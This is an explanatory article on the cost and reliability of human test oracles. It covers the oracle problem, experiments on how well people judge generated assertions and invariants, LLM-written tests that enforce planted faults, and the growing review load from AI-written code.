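# Human oracles: the cost and reliability of people judging whether outputs are correct

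## What is a human oracle, and when does testing depend on one?

In software testing, a test oracle is any procedure or source used to decide whether a program's output for a given input is correct. It can be a formal specification or a second program that computes the same thing. Often neither exists, so a person, called a human oracle, has to judge the output or write down beforehand what it should be. People do the same job for AI systems when they check summaries or advice that no program can grade.

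Every test needs an input and some way to tell whether the result is right. Computers have become good at supplying the inputs. In their 2015 survey, *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues look back on nearly four decades of research into generating inputs automatically, and observe that none of the advances shows whether the program behaved correctly.

### The oracle problem

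The term "test oracle" first appears in a 1978 paper by the computer scientist William Howden. The oracle problem is the difficulty of telling correct from incorrect behaviour for a given input. Elaine Weyuker described it in a 1982 paper on what she called non-testable programs. Her central case is a program that people write because they do not know the answer. For example, an engineer who simulates the airflow over a new wing has no table of true figures to compare with the output.

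Weyuker pointed out that testers of such programs rely on partial oracles, which catch some errors but miss others. Kaner's *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* gives an example: few people know offhand what 1.465732 × 2.74312 is, but anyone can see that it is not 7,000,000. The testing consultancy DevelopSense uses the example of the cosine, which always lies between −1 and 1, so an output of 4.2 is wrong for any angle.

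Patel and Hierons (2018), in *A mapping study on testing non-testable systems*, describe an oracle as the mechanism that predicts the expected outcome and compares the output with it. Barr and colleagues define an oracle more loosely, as a partial function *D* that takes a record of what the tester did and how the program responded, and returns true or false, though for some records it has no answer. This definition suits people better because a person can often give a verdict (a judgment that one output is correct or incorrect) without being able to work out the right answer, and sometimes can't give a verdict at all.

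### Four sources of verdicts

Barr and colleagues collected 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 and sorted them by where the verdict comes from.

The largest group, 317 publications, concerns specified oracles, which are based on a formal statement of required behaviour. One of the survey's examples is a rule for a stack, a list where items are added and removed at the top. Pushing an item onto a stack and then popping it off must restore the original stack, unless the stack was already full. A tool can run the program, check the result against the rule and report any mismatch. But most projects have no such specification, and the specifications that do exist soon go out of date.

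A derived oracle draws on other material, such as documentation, an earlier release or a known relation between outputs. For example, a tester can check a program that computes *eˣ* without knowing *e*^0.3, because the outputs for 0.3 and −0.3 must multiply to 1, allowing for rounding. Regression testing, which checks that a change has not broken what worked before, uses the previous version as a derived oracle and so assumes that version was right.

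Testers can use an implicit oracle without knowing what a program is for, because a crash or an illegal memory access is nearly always an error. They use this to test programs by feeding them large amounts of random input and watching for crashes. However, a crash can be the desired result in a system built to find crashes.

Where none of these is available, a human tester has to check the behaviour. The survey describes this situation as normal for many systems and for most testing in industry, but only 56 of the 694 publications up to 2012 (about 8%) dealt with it.

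According to Barr and colleagues, people judge outputs using informal specifications, expectations, norms and knowledge of the domain. James Bach and Michael Bolton, who train software testers, give a more detailed account, in which a tester compares the program's behaviour with eight kinds of expectation, including its past behaviour, comparable products, the claims in its documentation and its apparent purpose. Kaner finds this list useful for explaining a bug to somebody else but doubts that it describes how testers decide. He knows of no research that supports it, and misbehaviour often seems obvious to him without any comparison. He also cites laboratory work by the psychologist Lee Brooks, in which people sorted things into categories and gave a rule for each choice. Over a long series, similarity to earlier items predicted their choices better than the rules did. If testers work the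 same way, much of what a human oracle knows consists of remembered cases, and a tester asked to write it down as rules will not capture all of it.

### Why generated tests still need a person

Tools such as EvoSuite and Randoop write tests for existing code. They choose inputs, run the program and record its output in an assertion, a line of code that fails the test if a stated condition is false. At first sight, this removes the need for a human oracle.

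Pastore, Mariani and Fraser, in *CrowdOracles*, give the example of a calculator with a faulty sum operation that always returns 0. A test generation tool calls it with 5 and 3 and writes `assertEquals(0, sum(5,3))`, when the right assertion is `assertEquals(8, sum(5,3))`. The tool has recorded what the program does, and nothing in the program reveals what it should do. The test passes on the faulty calculator and will fail once somebody repairs the sum. Harman, O'Hearn and Sengupta (2025), in *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing*, call this the "Regression Only Trap". A test that must pass on the current code can catch later changes, but never a bug that is already there.

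Anyone who glances at the calculator will spot the mistake, but many faults are harder to see. A shop might promise 10% off orders of €100 or more, while its code applies the discount only to orders of more than €100. A customer whose basket comes to exactly €100 then pays €100 instead of €90, and the program finishes normally with a believable price. Similarly, a hospital system might let a receptionist open a psychiatrist's notes, returning "access allowed" just as it would for the psychiatrist. An implicit oracle would miss both faults, and a generated assertion would record the wrong price or permission as expected. Only somebody who knows the shop's offer or the hospital's policy can recognize the error. *Fail-Aware and Explainable Test Oracle Prediction* (2026) calls such errors "silent semantic faults".

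Language models can use variable names and comments to guess what the programmer meant, but they still seem to need a human oracle. In *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024) gave four models correct and faulty code from 24 Java projects, paired with correct and wrong assertions, to see whether the models followed the code's intended behaviour or its actual behaviour. The models mostly followed the actual behaviour, with accuracy below 50% in some settings, and the researchers concluded that a person needs to inspect every suggestion. Performance rose by up to 15.4% when the tests had names chosen by developers instead of EvoSuite's, which makes sense because meaningful names reflect what somebody intended.

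Those models are now old. A more recent paper, *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis, 2026), used 145 real code changes from three large Python libraries, SciPy, Qiskit and pandas. The researchers planted small faults in the changed code. They kept a fault only if the project's own tests missed it and a language model, shown both the correct and faulty versions, could write a test that distinguished them. They then had Claude Haiku 4.5 write tests from the faulty version, without seeing the correct one. Depending on the library, 8.4% to 16.9% of these tests enforced the fault, meaning they passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code. Only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed it. In one SciPy case, the planted fault inverted a check for a missing optimizer, so an ordinary call raised an error, and the generated test required that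 error. After the researchers replayed later changes to the libraries, 83% to 91% of the fault-enforcing tests still enforced the fault.

The set-up partly determined this outcome. The model revised each test for up to six turns to make it pass on the faulty code, as existing tools do, and those tools would have discarded the few tests that revealed a fault. Haiku is also far from the strongest model available. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how a better model would do with a written requirement. But for every fault in the sample, a model could write a test that exposed it once the correct version was identified. That information was the main thing missing in the second stage, and a requirement that supplied it would have to come from a person.

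In *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta*, Becker, Chen and colleagues (2026) generated tests that pass on the existing code and fail on a proposed change. Such a failure proves that the change altered the program's behaviour, but not that the alteration is a mistake. That depends on what they call the general oracle, the true expected behaviour, which is "often ill-defined and only partly knowable". Over about six weeks, they therefore sent 41 engineers a short chat message asking whether the change in behaviour was intended. Eight engineers confirmed a bug, and four of the eight bugs would have caused serious failures.

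### Writing expected results and judging actual ones

A human oracle can write the expected result before the program runs or judge the output afterwards. For `sum(5,3)`, the person might write down 8 in advance, or see the program return 0 and call it wrong. Barr and colleagues likewise divide human oracle cost, the effort people spend on this work, into writing test oracles and evaluating test outcomes. Attempts to reduce that effort try to give people less to check or make the checking easier.

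Someone who writes an expected result has to produce the answer, whereas someone who judges an output may only need to recognise that 7,000,000 is absurd. But a computer can reuse a written assertion every time the program changes, while an unrecorded judgment applies to only one output. Also, only the judge sees the program's answer while working.

Many real tasks combine judging and writing. Pastore and colleagues showed paid online workers a generated assertion together with the code's documentation. A worker could accept the assertion, mark it for removal, or replace it with a correct one. Workers could also answer that the documentation did not contain enough information to decide, which is the case that "partial" covers in the formal definition.

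### Four outcomes of a verdict

An oracle can accept an incorrect output, which is called a miss, or reject a correct one, which is called a false alarm. Kaner takes both terms from decision theory, and he thinks these errors justify softening the usual definition of an oracle. He defines it as a tool that *helps* a tester decide whether the program passed, and that will sometimes point to the wrong decision.

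Part of the reason is that no oracle checks everything. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) gives the example of a function that must return its input in sorted order and leave the original list unchanged. A test that checks only the order will pass a function that scrambles the original, which is a miss. A test that requires one particular order among items with equal keys may fail a correct function, which is a false alarm. Kaner borrows another example from the tester Doug Hoffman, in which a program adds 2 and 2 and returns 4, but takes ten hours. An automated comparison with 4 would pass the program, and so would a tester who followed a script to the letter, but most people testing by hand would notice the delay. Human oracles have an advantage even where an automatic check exists, because people can react to things that nobody thought to specify.

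Suppose now that a judge looks at 100 outputs, of which 10 are in fact incorrect. The figures are invented.

| | Judge says "incorrect" | Judge says "correct" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output is incorrect | 7 errors caught | 3 misses | 10 |
| Output is correct | 9 false alarms | 81 rightly accepted | 90 |
| Total | 16 | 84 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of all outputs that are in fact incorrect, here 10 in 100, or 10%. Sensitivity is the share of incorrect outputs that the judge calls incorrect, here 7 of 10, or 70%. Specificity is the share of correct outputs that the judge calls correct, here 81 of 90, or 90%. Describing a judge requires both sensitivity and specificity, because someone who approved all 100 outputs without reading them would have a sensitivity of zero but would still be right 90 times, compared with 88 for the judge in the table.

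Many papers write "false positive" and "false negative" instead, but they don't all use the terms the same way. In *GAssert* (2021), a paper on a tool for improving assertions, a false positive is a false alarm, meaning an assertion that fails when the program is in a correct state. Konstantinou and colleagues count a *correct* assertion as the positive case, which reverses the labels.

Barr and colleagues express the same two errors in logic, using a ground truth *G*, an oracle that always gives the right answer. An oracle *D* is sound if *D*(*a*) ⇒ *G*(*a*), meaning that everything it accepts is correct, so it never misses an error. It is complete if *G*(*a*) ⇒ *D*(*a*), meaning that it accepts everything correct, so it raises no false alarms. In general, no oracle is both sound and complete, though they allow that a person might be, if "correct" is taken to mean whatever that person judges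 to be correct. This view seems right for a client choosing a colour scheme, but it does not work for the shop's discount, because the tester's opinion of the price does not change the offer.

To count a person's errors, an experimenter needs a ground truth that doesn't depend on that person's judgment. Pastore and colleagues created one by planting faults in Java's standard Stack class, generating tests from the faulty copies and running those tests on the original. A test that failed on the original probably contained a wrong assertion, and the researchers confirmed this by hand before any worker saw the assertion. Experiments with known answers like these have measured how often people misjudge software.

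## What does it cost to have a person check outputs?

The main expense is the checker's time. A person who needs three minutes for each verdict will spend 50 hours on 1,000 outputs. Three minutes is realistic for small pieces of code. In *Does Automated Unit Test Generation Really Help Software Testers?*, Fraser, Staats and colleagues (2015) estimated roughly that long for people reading machine-made tests of a small Java program that handles fractions. A doctor's time checking medical advice costs more than a student's time checking a list.

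### The parts of one verdict

To judge an output, a person has to understand the input, work out the right answer and compare it with the output. To check the shop's discount, the tester reads the basket, looks up the offer, calculates the price and compares it with the charge. If the tester calls an output incorrect, somebody also has to find out what went wrong, and that work is wasted if the output was correct.

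For *n* outputs, the time spent is therefore

*n* × (*u* + *w* + *c*) + *a* × *f*

where *u*, *w* and *c* are the minutes needed to understand the input, work out the answer and compare, *a* is the number of false alarms, and *f* is the minutes needed to clear up each one. The formula leaves out follow-up on real errors, because that time goes into repairing the program.

As an invented example, suppose the three minutes consist of one minute to understand the input, one and a half to work out the answer and half a minute to compare it with the output. If a machine generates the inputs and each takes three minutes to understand, a verdict takes five minutes and the 1,000 outputs take 83 hours instead of 50. The imaginary judge in the earlier table raised 9 false alarms per 100 outputs. At that rate there would be 90 here, which would add another 30 hours at 20 minutes each.

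When inputs are machine-made, the part of the tester's work that grows most is understanding the input. Barr and colleagues explain that a generator with no information about how a program is normally used will produce unfamiliar situations, and the tester has to make sense of each one before judging the result.

Fraser and colleagues give an example from a class (a unit of Java code) that represents the type declaration at the top of an XML document. One of its methods changes the name of the document's main element. A person testing this method stored a name in a variable, set the element's name to it, read the name back and checked that the two matched. The test generator EvoSuite created a declaration whose three fields all contained "MGRFCXLD", set the name to "MGRFCXLD" again, and checked that the description of the whole object was "[nu.xom.DocType: MGRFCXLD]". A reader has to trace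 the string back to see what it stands for, then decide whether the description has the right form. The reader might also notice that the name never changed, so the test would pass even if the method did nothing.

### How much to check, and how hard each item is

Barr and colleagues divide attempts to reduce human oracle cost into two kinds. Quantitative reduction gives the tester less to check while still exercising as much of the program, for example by dropping redundant tests or removing steps that don't affect a test's result. Qualitative reduction makes each test easier to understand and judge, such as by using a real street address instead of random letters.

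In the 50-hour example, halving the number of outputs saves 25 hours, and cutting each verdict from three minutes to two saves almost 17. Doing both brings the total down to under 17 hours. But the two aims can conflict, because a generator that fits more behaviour into fewer tests may make each output harder to judge. Familiar inputs are also more likely to miss certain faults that strange ones are good at exposing.

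### What an hour with EvoSuite bought

Researchers long assumed that a test generator saves people most of the work, since they only have to check results. In *Does Automated Test Generation Really Help Software Testers?*, Fraser, Staats and colleagues (2013) tested this assumption with 49 people, most of them students. The team planted five faults in each of three small Java classes. Each participant had an hour to write tests for one class, using its documentation as the guide to correct behaviour. Some wrote their tests by hand, while the others started from tests generated by EvoSuite and had to find and correct the assertions that recorded faulty behaviour.

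The 2015 paper added a second experiment, in which 48 students each tested one class by hand and another with EvoSuite. The table gives the averages from that experiment. Branch coverage is the share of the code's branches (such as the "yes" and "no" sides of a condition) that the tests run. A wrong test is one that fails on the correct version of the class, meaning it checks for the wrong behaviour.

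| Class tested | Branch coverage: by hand / EvoSuite | Faults found, out of 5: by hand / EvoSuite | Wrong tests at the end: by hand / EvoSuite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option (command-line options) | 19% / 82% | 0.6 / 0.3 | 1.6 / 10.5 |
| Rational (fractions) | 82% / 83% | 1.2 / 1.9 | 9.5 / 5.1 |
| DocType (XML declarations) | 27% / 81% | 1.0 / 0.8 | 2.1 / 3.2 |
| ArrayIntList (lists of integers) | 50% / 79% | 0.1 / 0.8 | 1.8 / 2.5 |

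EvoSuite raised coverage a great deal for three of the four classes, but none of the differences in faults found was statistically significant. With about 12 people for each combination, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit or harm. The first experiment had similar results. For Option, median branch coverage was 21% by hand and 86% with EvoSuite, but people found an average of 0.9 faults by hand and 0.4 with EvoSuite.

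The generated tests could have exposed more faults than they did. In the first experiment, the tests that EvoSuite initially produced for Option could have exposed three of the five faults on average if the participants had corrected every wrong assertion. The participants had plenty of inputs but lacked correct verdicts on the results.

Fraser and colleagues saved a copy of the tests each time a participant ran them, to see how participants spent the hour. In the first experiment, EvoSuite users working on Rational spent the first 20 to 30 minutes working out what the generated tests did. The figure of three minutes per test comes from this period. People working by hand started writing tests immediately and had nearly caught up on coverage within 40 minutes.

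EvoSuite users in the first experiment had about 47 tests for Option. Reading them at three minutes each would take well over two hours, but participants had only one hour. This may partly explain why the number of wrong tests hardly fell during the session, although the researchers also suspected that people found the generated tests hard to understand or correct.

The participants agreed that confirming an assertion is easier than writing one, but they often complained that EvoSuite gave them too many to check. Tests written by hand had about 1.5 assertions on average, while the EvoSuite users' tests averaged as many as 4.9, depending on the class.

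Bad tests also take time. During the first experiment, a configuration mistake prevented EvoSuite from loading a file that DocType needed, so many of the tests EvoSuite generated expected an error that would not normally occur. No participant pointed this out. They deleted some of the tests early on but were reluctant to throw out the whole set, and seem to have spent most of their effort trying to use it.

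Everybody in these experiments had a fixed hour, so the results show what people achieved in that time but not whether EvoSuite could save any of it. Rojas, Fraser and Arcuri (2015), in *Automated Unit Test Generation during Software Development*, came closer to measuring the time saved. They asked 41 students to write both a class and its tests, once with EvoSuite and once without. With the tool, students spent 36% less time on their test files. The saving ranged from about 12 minutes on one class (from 25.0 to 12.6) to a minute and a half on another (from 20.0 to 18.5).

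Part of this saving may have come from students checking less. They could copy whichever generated tests they liked and ignore the rest. With EvoSuite, their programs were not clearly better or worse, but they felt less certain that their code was correct. For three of the four classes, students who spent longer on the tests tended to write programs with fewer failures, though the groups were too small to establish a link. The timer also ran only while a test file was being used in the editor, so it would have missed time spent reading the specification elsewhere.

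### Asking engineers about failing tests at Meta

The students in these experiments had to deal with the generated tests directly, but most engineers at Meta never see them. Becker and colleagues asked engineers only whether a change in behaviour was intended. Harman and colleagues, who proposed the approach, call the tests behind such questions catching tests.

The approach uses a lot of computing to save a small amount of human attention. A generated test is useful if it is ready before the first colleague looks at the change. Harman and colleagues put the typical wait for that first response at around eight hours, which leaves plenty of time to generate tests and discard most of them.

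Becker and colleagues analysed 22,126 tests generated by several techniques. Only 231 of them, about 1%, passed on the old code and failed on the new. The most productive technique had a language model infer what a code change was supposed to do and how it might go wrong, and it produced at least one such test for 7.9% of the changes it was used on. Most of these failures were false alarms. A test might fail because it relied on a method the engineer had deliberately altered, or because a server was down.

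The team therefore filtered the failures before asking others to review them. Its engineers reviewed 600 by hand to learn what false alarms look like. They also used fixed rules and several language models to score each failure. Discarding the failures with the lowest scores cut human review by about 70%. The team believes it lost no real bugs, but the paper does not prove this.

Engineers reported that dismissing an intended change took a few minutes at most. If each of the 33 questions that led to no confirmed bug took five minutes, the total would be 2 hours and 45 minutes, or about 20 minutes for each of the eight real bugs. This estimate relies on the engineers' memory rather than measured times, and it leaves out the hours the team spent on the 600 failures, which the paper does not give.

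The questions were quick to answer partly because they went to people who had just written the code and hardly needed to work out what it was doing. It also helped that the team described the change in behaviour, for example that an expression used to be true and was now false, and asked whether that was expected, rather than sending the test. The researchers think a question about the order of items in a large data structure would take orders of magnitude longer to dismiss, so they gave higher priority to failures that an engineer could dismiss easily.

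### Time spent reviewing AI-written code

Developers who use AI write less code themselves and have more code to check. They do some of this checking as they work, and colleagues do some in code review, where they read a proposed change (often called a pull request) before it joins the shared code. Reviewers also comment on structure and documentation, so the time they spend on review is an upper limit on the time they spend deciding whether the code is correct.

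Reviewing code took developers considerable time even before AI. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) cites earlier estimates that developers spend 10–15% of their time on code review, and that at Google they spend about an hour actively steering each change from submission to integration.

Surveys suggest that AI has saved less time on reviewing than on other tasks. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed developers twice, and in the second survey 82% said they spent less time writing code. Reviewing was the only one of six tasks for which the average answer did not indicate a saving. Some participants said they had become less cautious over time, while others said that checking took more and more of their time. A developer quoted in *The Fast and Spurious* (2025) complained that colleagues saved time by generating code and documents that others then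 had to correct. Such surveys rely on people's impressions of how they spend their time, which can be wrong.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), from the evaluation group METR, analysed usable, labelled screen recordings of developers working with AI on 44 programming tasks. The developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up what the AI had produced. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, so some of that time went on code they then rejected. The 9% includes repairs as well as checking, but not the time colleagues spent on the finished change. The tools are nearly two years old, and today's agents produce far more code per request.

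Developers may also read more slowly because they believe that an AI wrote the code. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four short Python files. Some passages were labelled as generated by a language model, but people had written all of the code. Participants looked at a passage for longer when it was labelled, by up to 60% for more complex code. Their eyes moved across it in similar steps either way, which the researchers take to mean that they read it no more thoroughly. The files contained planted faults, but the researchers did not count how many of them the participants found, so the study does not show whether the extra time helped them find more.

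The largest of these measurements comes from a software company whose technology chief told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests up to April 2026. Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level but reviewers to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to acceptance than others of similar size by the same developer in the same month.

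That 20% is calendar time, which includes nights, meetings and waiting for replies, so it does not measure how many minutes anyone spent reading. The company also did not assign AI to tasks at random, so the labelled changes may have been harder in ways unrelated to their size.

He and colleagues also found that reviewers did not look closely at much of the added load. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review grew from about 19% to 84%. Reviewers approved roughly twice as many changes without comment, while the typical reviewer still commented on about three a month.

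Something similar may be happening in public projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI-related code on GitHub, a site where developers share and review code, and used review activity to estimate human attention. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the amount of code from a typical regular contributor rose by 183%. The study also found 42 accounts with at least 300 changes accepted in a single quarter, or about five every working day, and these changes drew far fewer comments than others. But comments are an imperfect measure of attention, because a reviewer may read every line, find nothing wrong, and approve the change without commenting.

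## How often do people misjudge whether software is correct?

In experiments where people judge whether assertions or invariants about a small program are correct, they usually accept around half of the wrong ones (misses) and reject roughly a tenth to a third of the right ones (false alarms). An invariant is a property that supposedly holds on every run of a program, such as "the size is never negative".

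Researchers like this task because a single counterexample proves an assertion wrong, but an assertion is harder to judge than one output. A tester can check what a shop charged for one basket with one calculation, whereas checking that "the price never falls below 90% of the total" requires considering every possible basket. People who look at one output at a time may therefore make fewer mistakes than these experiments suggest.

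### Sorting machine-made invariants

Daikon runs a program many times and reports properties that held on every run. Some are real rules of the program, but others held only by accident, and a person has to discard those. For example, if no test ever fills a stack, Daikon may report that the stack is never full.

*Understanding User Understanding* (Staats, Hong and colleagues, 2012) measured how well people judge correctness. The team used Daikon to generate invariants for three Java classes, which handle stacks, matrices and polynomials. Between 17% and 35% of the invariants were wrong. The team identified these by trying to break each invariant with 100,000 random tests and then with a purpose-built generator that ran for 24 hours. Three of the researchers then examined the invariants that passed by hand. These checks may have missed a few wrong invariants, but the ones they labelled wrong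 are certainly wrong.

The participants were 11 graduate students at one South Korean university and 19 undergraduates at another. Each received a printout of one class and spent 20 to 25 minutes writing five invariants to learn the code. They then marked 84 to 127 of Daikon's invariants as right or wrong, with 24 to 42 seconds for each. The researchers told them to treat the program as correct, so they only had to decide whether an invariant matched what the code does.

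| Class | Graduate students: misses / false alarms | Undergraduates: misses / false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Stack | 44.5% / 9.1% | 58.6% / 25.5% |
| Matrix | 26.1% / 24.1% | 39.9% / 31.0% |
| Polynomial | 53.9% / 28.6% | 45.3% / 31.7% |

The paper's introduction gives the highest false alarm rate as 39.8%, but its detailed results support 31.7%. Even these figures are probably too high, because invariants that students left unmarked seem to have counted as mistakes. Each individual score in the paper is a whole number of invariants divided by the full set, including any left blank. The excess is probably small, since most students left few blanks.

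Staats and colleagues had expected people to accept some wrong invariants, but were surprised that they also rejected correct ones. A person who rejects a correct invariant has to believe in a counterexample that doesn't exist. Individual results also varied widely. Among the undergraduates who worked on polynomials, one caught 12 of the 14 wrong invariants and another caught only one.

The researchers checked whether misjudgments correlated with the length of the invariants, the operators in them, or the students' grades, experience and confidence. No correlation was above 0.3, and none was consistent across the classes. For most invariants, some students misjudged them and others did not. The researchers had expected most to be either easy for everybody or hard for everybody, in which case a tool could stop producing the hard kind.

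A few did fool more than 80% of the students. One was about a method called `top`, which returns the item at the top of the stack, or `null` (Java's marker for "no object") if the stack is empty. Daikon reported that `top` returns `null` exactly when the stack is empty. That sounds like what the programmer wanted, but it is wrong, because somebody can push `null` onto the stack, and `top` then returns `null` even though the stack isn't empty.

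### Why an earlier experiment found the task easy

Ten years earlier, Nimmer and Ernst concluded in *Invariant Inference for Static Checking* that users "effortlessly discard poor suggestions" from Daikon. They asked 41 programmers, most of them graduate students, to add annotations (invariants and similar statements) to small Java classes. The programmers had to continue until ESC/Java, a tool that analyses code without running it, could confirm that the code would never stop with a runtime error. Some participants started from Daikon's suggestions, only 37% of which were correct in the worst set. Most participants who commented on removing wrong suggestions said it was easy.

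The main difference from the later experiment is that ESC/Java warned the programmers about annotations it couldn't verify, whereas Staats's students had only a printout. The programmers only had to decide whether a warning was justified, not discover that something was wrong. Nimmer and Ernst also based their claim that removal was easy on interviews, and they didn't count how often people accepted wrong suggestions along the way. They did check the final annotations, and about 98% were verifiable for the two easier classes and 88% for the hardest, which nobody finished.

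Even with the warnings, some participants were misled. One class stored elements in a tree, and in the smaller test suites every parent happened to have a lower number than its child. Daikon reported this as a rule. The textbook's diagrams showed the same pattern, so some participants believed the rule and spent time trying to prove it.

The two results are compatible. People can remove wrong invariants fairly well once a tool has flagged them, but they are much worse at finding them without that help, which human oracles usually don't have.

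### More time for each assertion

Staats's students had less than a minute for each invariant, so they may have been rushed. *An Empirical Validation of Oracle Improvement* (Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues, 2019) used the same three software classes but gave people six assertions and 30 or 45 minutes, which is at least five minutes for each assertion. The participants were 33 master's students and six professional developers.

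The participants faced a harder question, however, because an assertion can be too weak as well as wrong. Suppose a method returns the larger of two numbers, and an assertion requires the result to be at least as large as both. This assertion never fails on a correct program. But if a fault makes the method return 1 for the inputs −1 and −110, the assertion still passes, because 1 is larger than both. A stronger assertion would also require the result to equal one of the inputs. Participants had to say whether each assertion could fail on correct behaviour, could pass on faulty behaviour, or had neither problem. They could also answer "I don't know".

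Only 29% of the answers were right, while 49% were wrong and 22% were "I don't know". Excluding the "don't know" answers, students were right 50 times out of 156, or 32%, about what they would have scored by picking one of the three options at random. The professionals were right 17 times out of 26, or 65%. That figure is rough because there were only six professionals, but the gap between the two groups was statistically significant. Students with 45 minutes did no better than students with 30.

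When an assertion failed on correct behaviour, people recognised this 21% of the time, chose another answer 54% of the time, and didn't know the rest of the time. When an assertion didn't have this flaw, they wrongly reported it about 19% of the time. These figures cover only this flaw, so they can be compared with the earlier results.

So the participants still did poorly with more time, although the comparison isn't quite fair. Jahangirova and colleagues favoured assertions about what a particular method does over general properties, such as a variable staying unchanged. Many of Daikon's invariants in the earlier experiment were general, and probably easier to judge. In the later experiment, participants most often named understanding the source code as their main difficulty, followed by understanding the assertions.

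### Judging assertions written by a language model

The largest and most recent of these experiments is reported in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026). Its participants were 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professional developers. The researchers used 26 short functions from HumanEval, OpenAI's collection of programming exercises for testing code generation. Older GPT models had written assertions about what each function returns. For each function, the researchers chose one right and one wrong assertion, leaving out any that were trivial or very long.

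Each participant judged ten assertions and rated their confidence from 0 to 5. The function's code and a short description of its purpose were on screen. As in the Daikon experiment, participants were to assume the code was correct. They took a little over two minutes per question on average.

The programmers accepted 74% of the right assertions but rejected only 49% of the wrong ones, about as many as a coin toss would have caught. They rejected only 26% of the right ones, so they could tell right from wrong to some extent, but they leaned towards accepting what they saw.

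Participants' confidence averaged about 4 out of 5, regardless of whether the assertion was correct or whether they had judged it correctly. A team could not have used these ratings to decide which verdicts to check again. The result also makes the 2002 interviews look less reassuring, because people who miss errors may well find the task easy.

Participants took 123 seconds on average when they caught a wrong assertion and 97 seconds when they accepted one. When the assertion was right, correct and incorrect answers took about the same time. People who notice a problem may spend extra time confirming it, so these times don't show that slowing down would help people catch more errors.

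### One wrong assertion, step by step

The function `common` takes two lists, `l1` and `l2`, and returns the elements they share, sorted and without repeats. The wrong assertion, with `ret` standing for the returned list, amounts to this:

```
ret == sorted([v for v in l1
               if v in l2 and ret.count(v) == 1])
```

The expression on the right keeps each element of `l1` that also appears in `l2` and occurs exactly once in the returned list, then sorts them. The assertion requires the result to equal the returned list.

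If `l1` is [1, 1, 2] and `l2` is [1, 4], the function correctly returns [1]. The assertion keeps each element of `l1` that is in `l2` and appears once in the returned list, so it keeps both 1s and drops the 2. It then compares [1] with [1, 1] and fails, even though the function's output is correct.

The error is easy to overlook because `ret.count(v) == 1` does check for repeats, but in the list that the function returned, not in the list that the assertion is building. The assertion also passes on both examples in the description of `common`, because neither has a repeated number in `l1`.

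Only 10% of the participants who saw this assertion rejected it, while 92% of those who saw the right one accepted it. No other function had such a large gap. The pattern was reversed for a function called `match_parens`, where 82% rejected the wrong assertion and only 18% accepted the right one. On average, about 14 people judged each assertion, so the figures for single functions are rough.

In this experiment, an assertion can also count as right even if it misses some bugs. The right assertion for `common` requires every returned element to be in both lists, and the returned list to be sorted without repeats. A broken function that always returned an empty list would pass. The assertion never fails on correct behaviour, but it accepts some incorrect behaviour, which is the weakness Jahangirova and colleagues asked about.

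Kaufman and Murali had participants separately rate how completely each assertion described the function. For the correct assertions, these ratings correlated only weakly with the number of artificial bugs each assertion catches (0.18, where 1 would be perfect agreement). So people had some sense of which assertions were stronger, but not enough to rely on.

### Do explanations help?

Language models often explain what they write, and Kaufman and Murali originally set out to test whether such explanations help. They registered a prediction that they would before collecting results. Some assertions had no comment. Others had a comment that matched the assertion exactly, was stricter, was looser, or was stricter in some ways and looser in others. For the correct assertion about `common`, the looser comment stated that the returned elements are sorted and appear in both lists, but omitted that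 they must not repeat.

The comments did not significantly improve accuracy, even when they matched the assertion exactly. People with an exact comment took about a fifth longer than people with no comment (115 seconds versus 94).

Loose comments seem to have done harm. Accuracy was 54% with loose comments, significantly lower than with exact comments. It was also lower than the 63% without comments, although that difference could be chance. Confidence was higher with loose comments (4.25) than without comments (3.99). A loose comment is short, true but incomplete, and easy to compare with the function's description, so readers may feel they have understood an assertion when they have understood only part of it.

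The comments were only one kind of explanation, though. They restated the assertion in English, and a reader who can't see what is wrong with the code may not see it in the comments either. An explanation that showed an input on which the assertion fails would help the reader in a quite different way.

### What people do while they judge

To find out how programmers reach their verdicts, the researchers asked ten more people to think aloud about five of the functions. They picked the three with the largest gaps between right and wrong assertions and the two with the smallest. All the assertions had exact comments.

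The participants often checked that each requirement in the description had a counterpart in the assertion. This works well when a requirement is plainly missing. One function had to check that its inputs were whole numbers, and people quickly noticed that the wrong assertion left this out. In the assertion about `common`, every requirement appears to have a counterpart, so this method doesn't reveal the error.

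Participants also traced the logic or tried examples. Only a counterexample proves an assertion wrong, but participants mostly looked for one after they had become suspicious, and were much less likely to do so when an assertion seemed fine. They used counterexamples in 18 of the 29 cases where they judged an assertion wrong, and in 14 of those 18 they were confirming an earlier impression.

In 12 of the 50 judgments, people relied at least partly on a feeling that the assertion looked right or wrong. Seven of those 12 judgments were mistaken, compared with 4 of the other 38. People probably relied on intuition when an assertion was hard to judge, so intuition may not have caused the mistakes. The ten participants were right 39 times out of 50, a higher rate than in the main experiment. Talking through each step may have helped, but the group was small and the functions were not chosen at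 random.

### Failures that appear in the output but go unreported

Testers find a fault only if they choose an input that makes the program fail and then notice the failure, so the number of faults they find depends on both. *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies* (Basili and Selby, 1987) reports an experiment in which 32 professional programmers and 42 advanced students looked for faults by reading code, by testing the program's functions, or by writing tests that run every statement. In the two testing conditions, a person could do badly because they chose poor inputs, didn't check the output carefully enough, or both.

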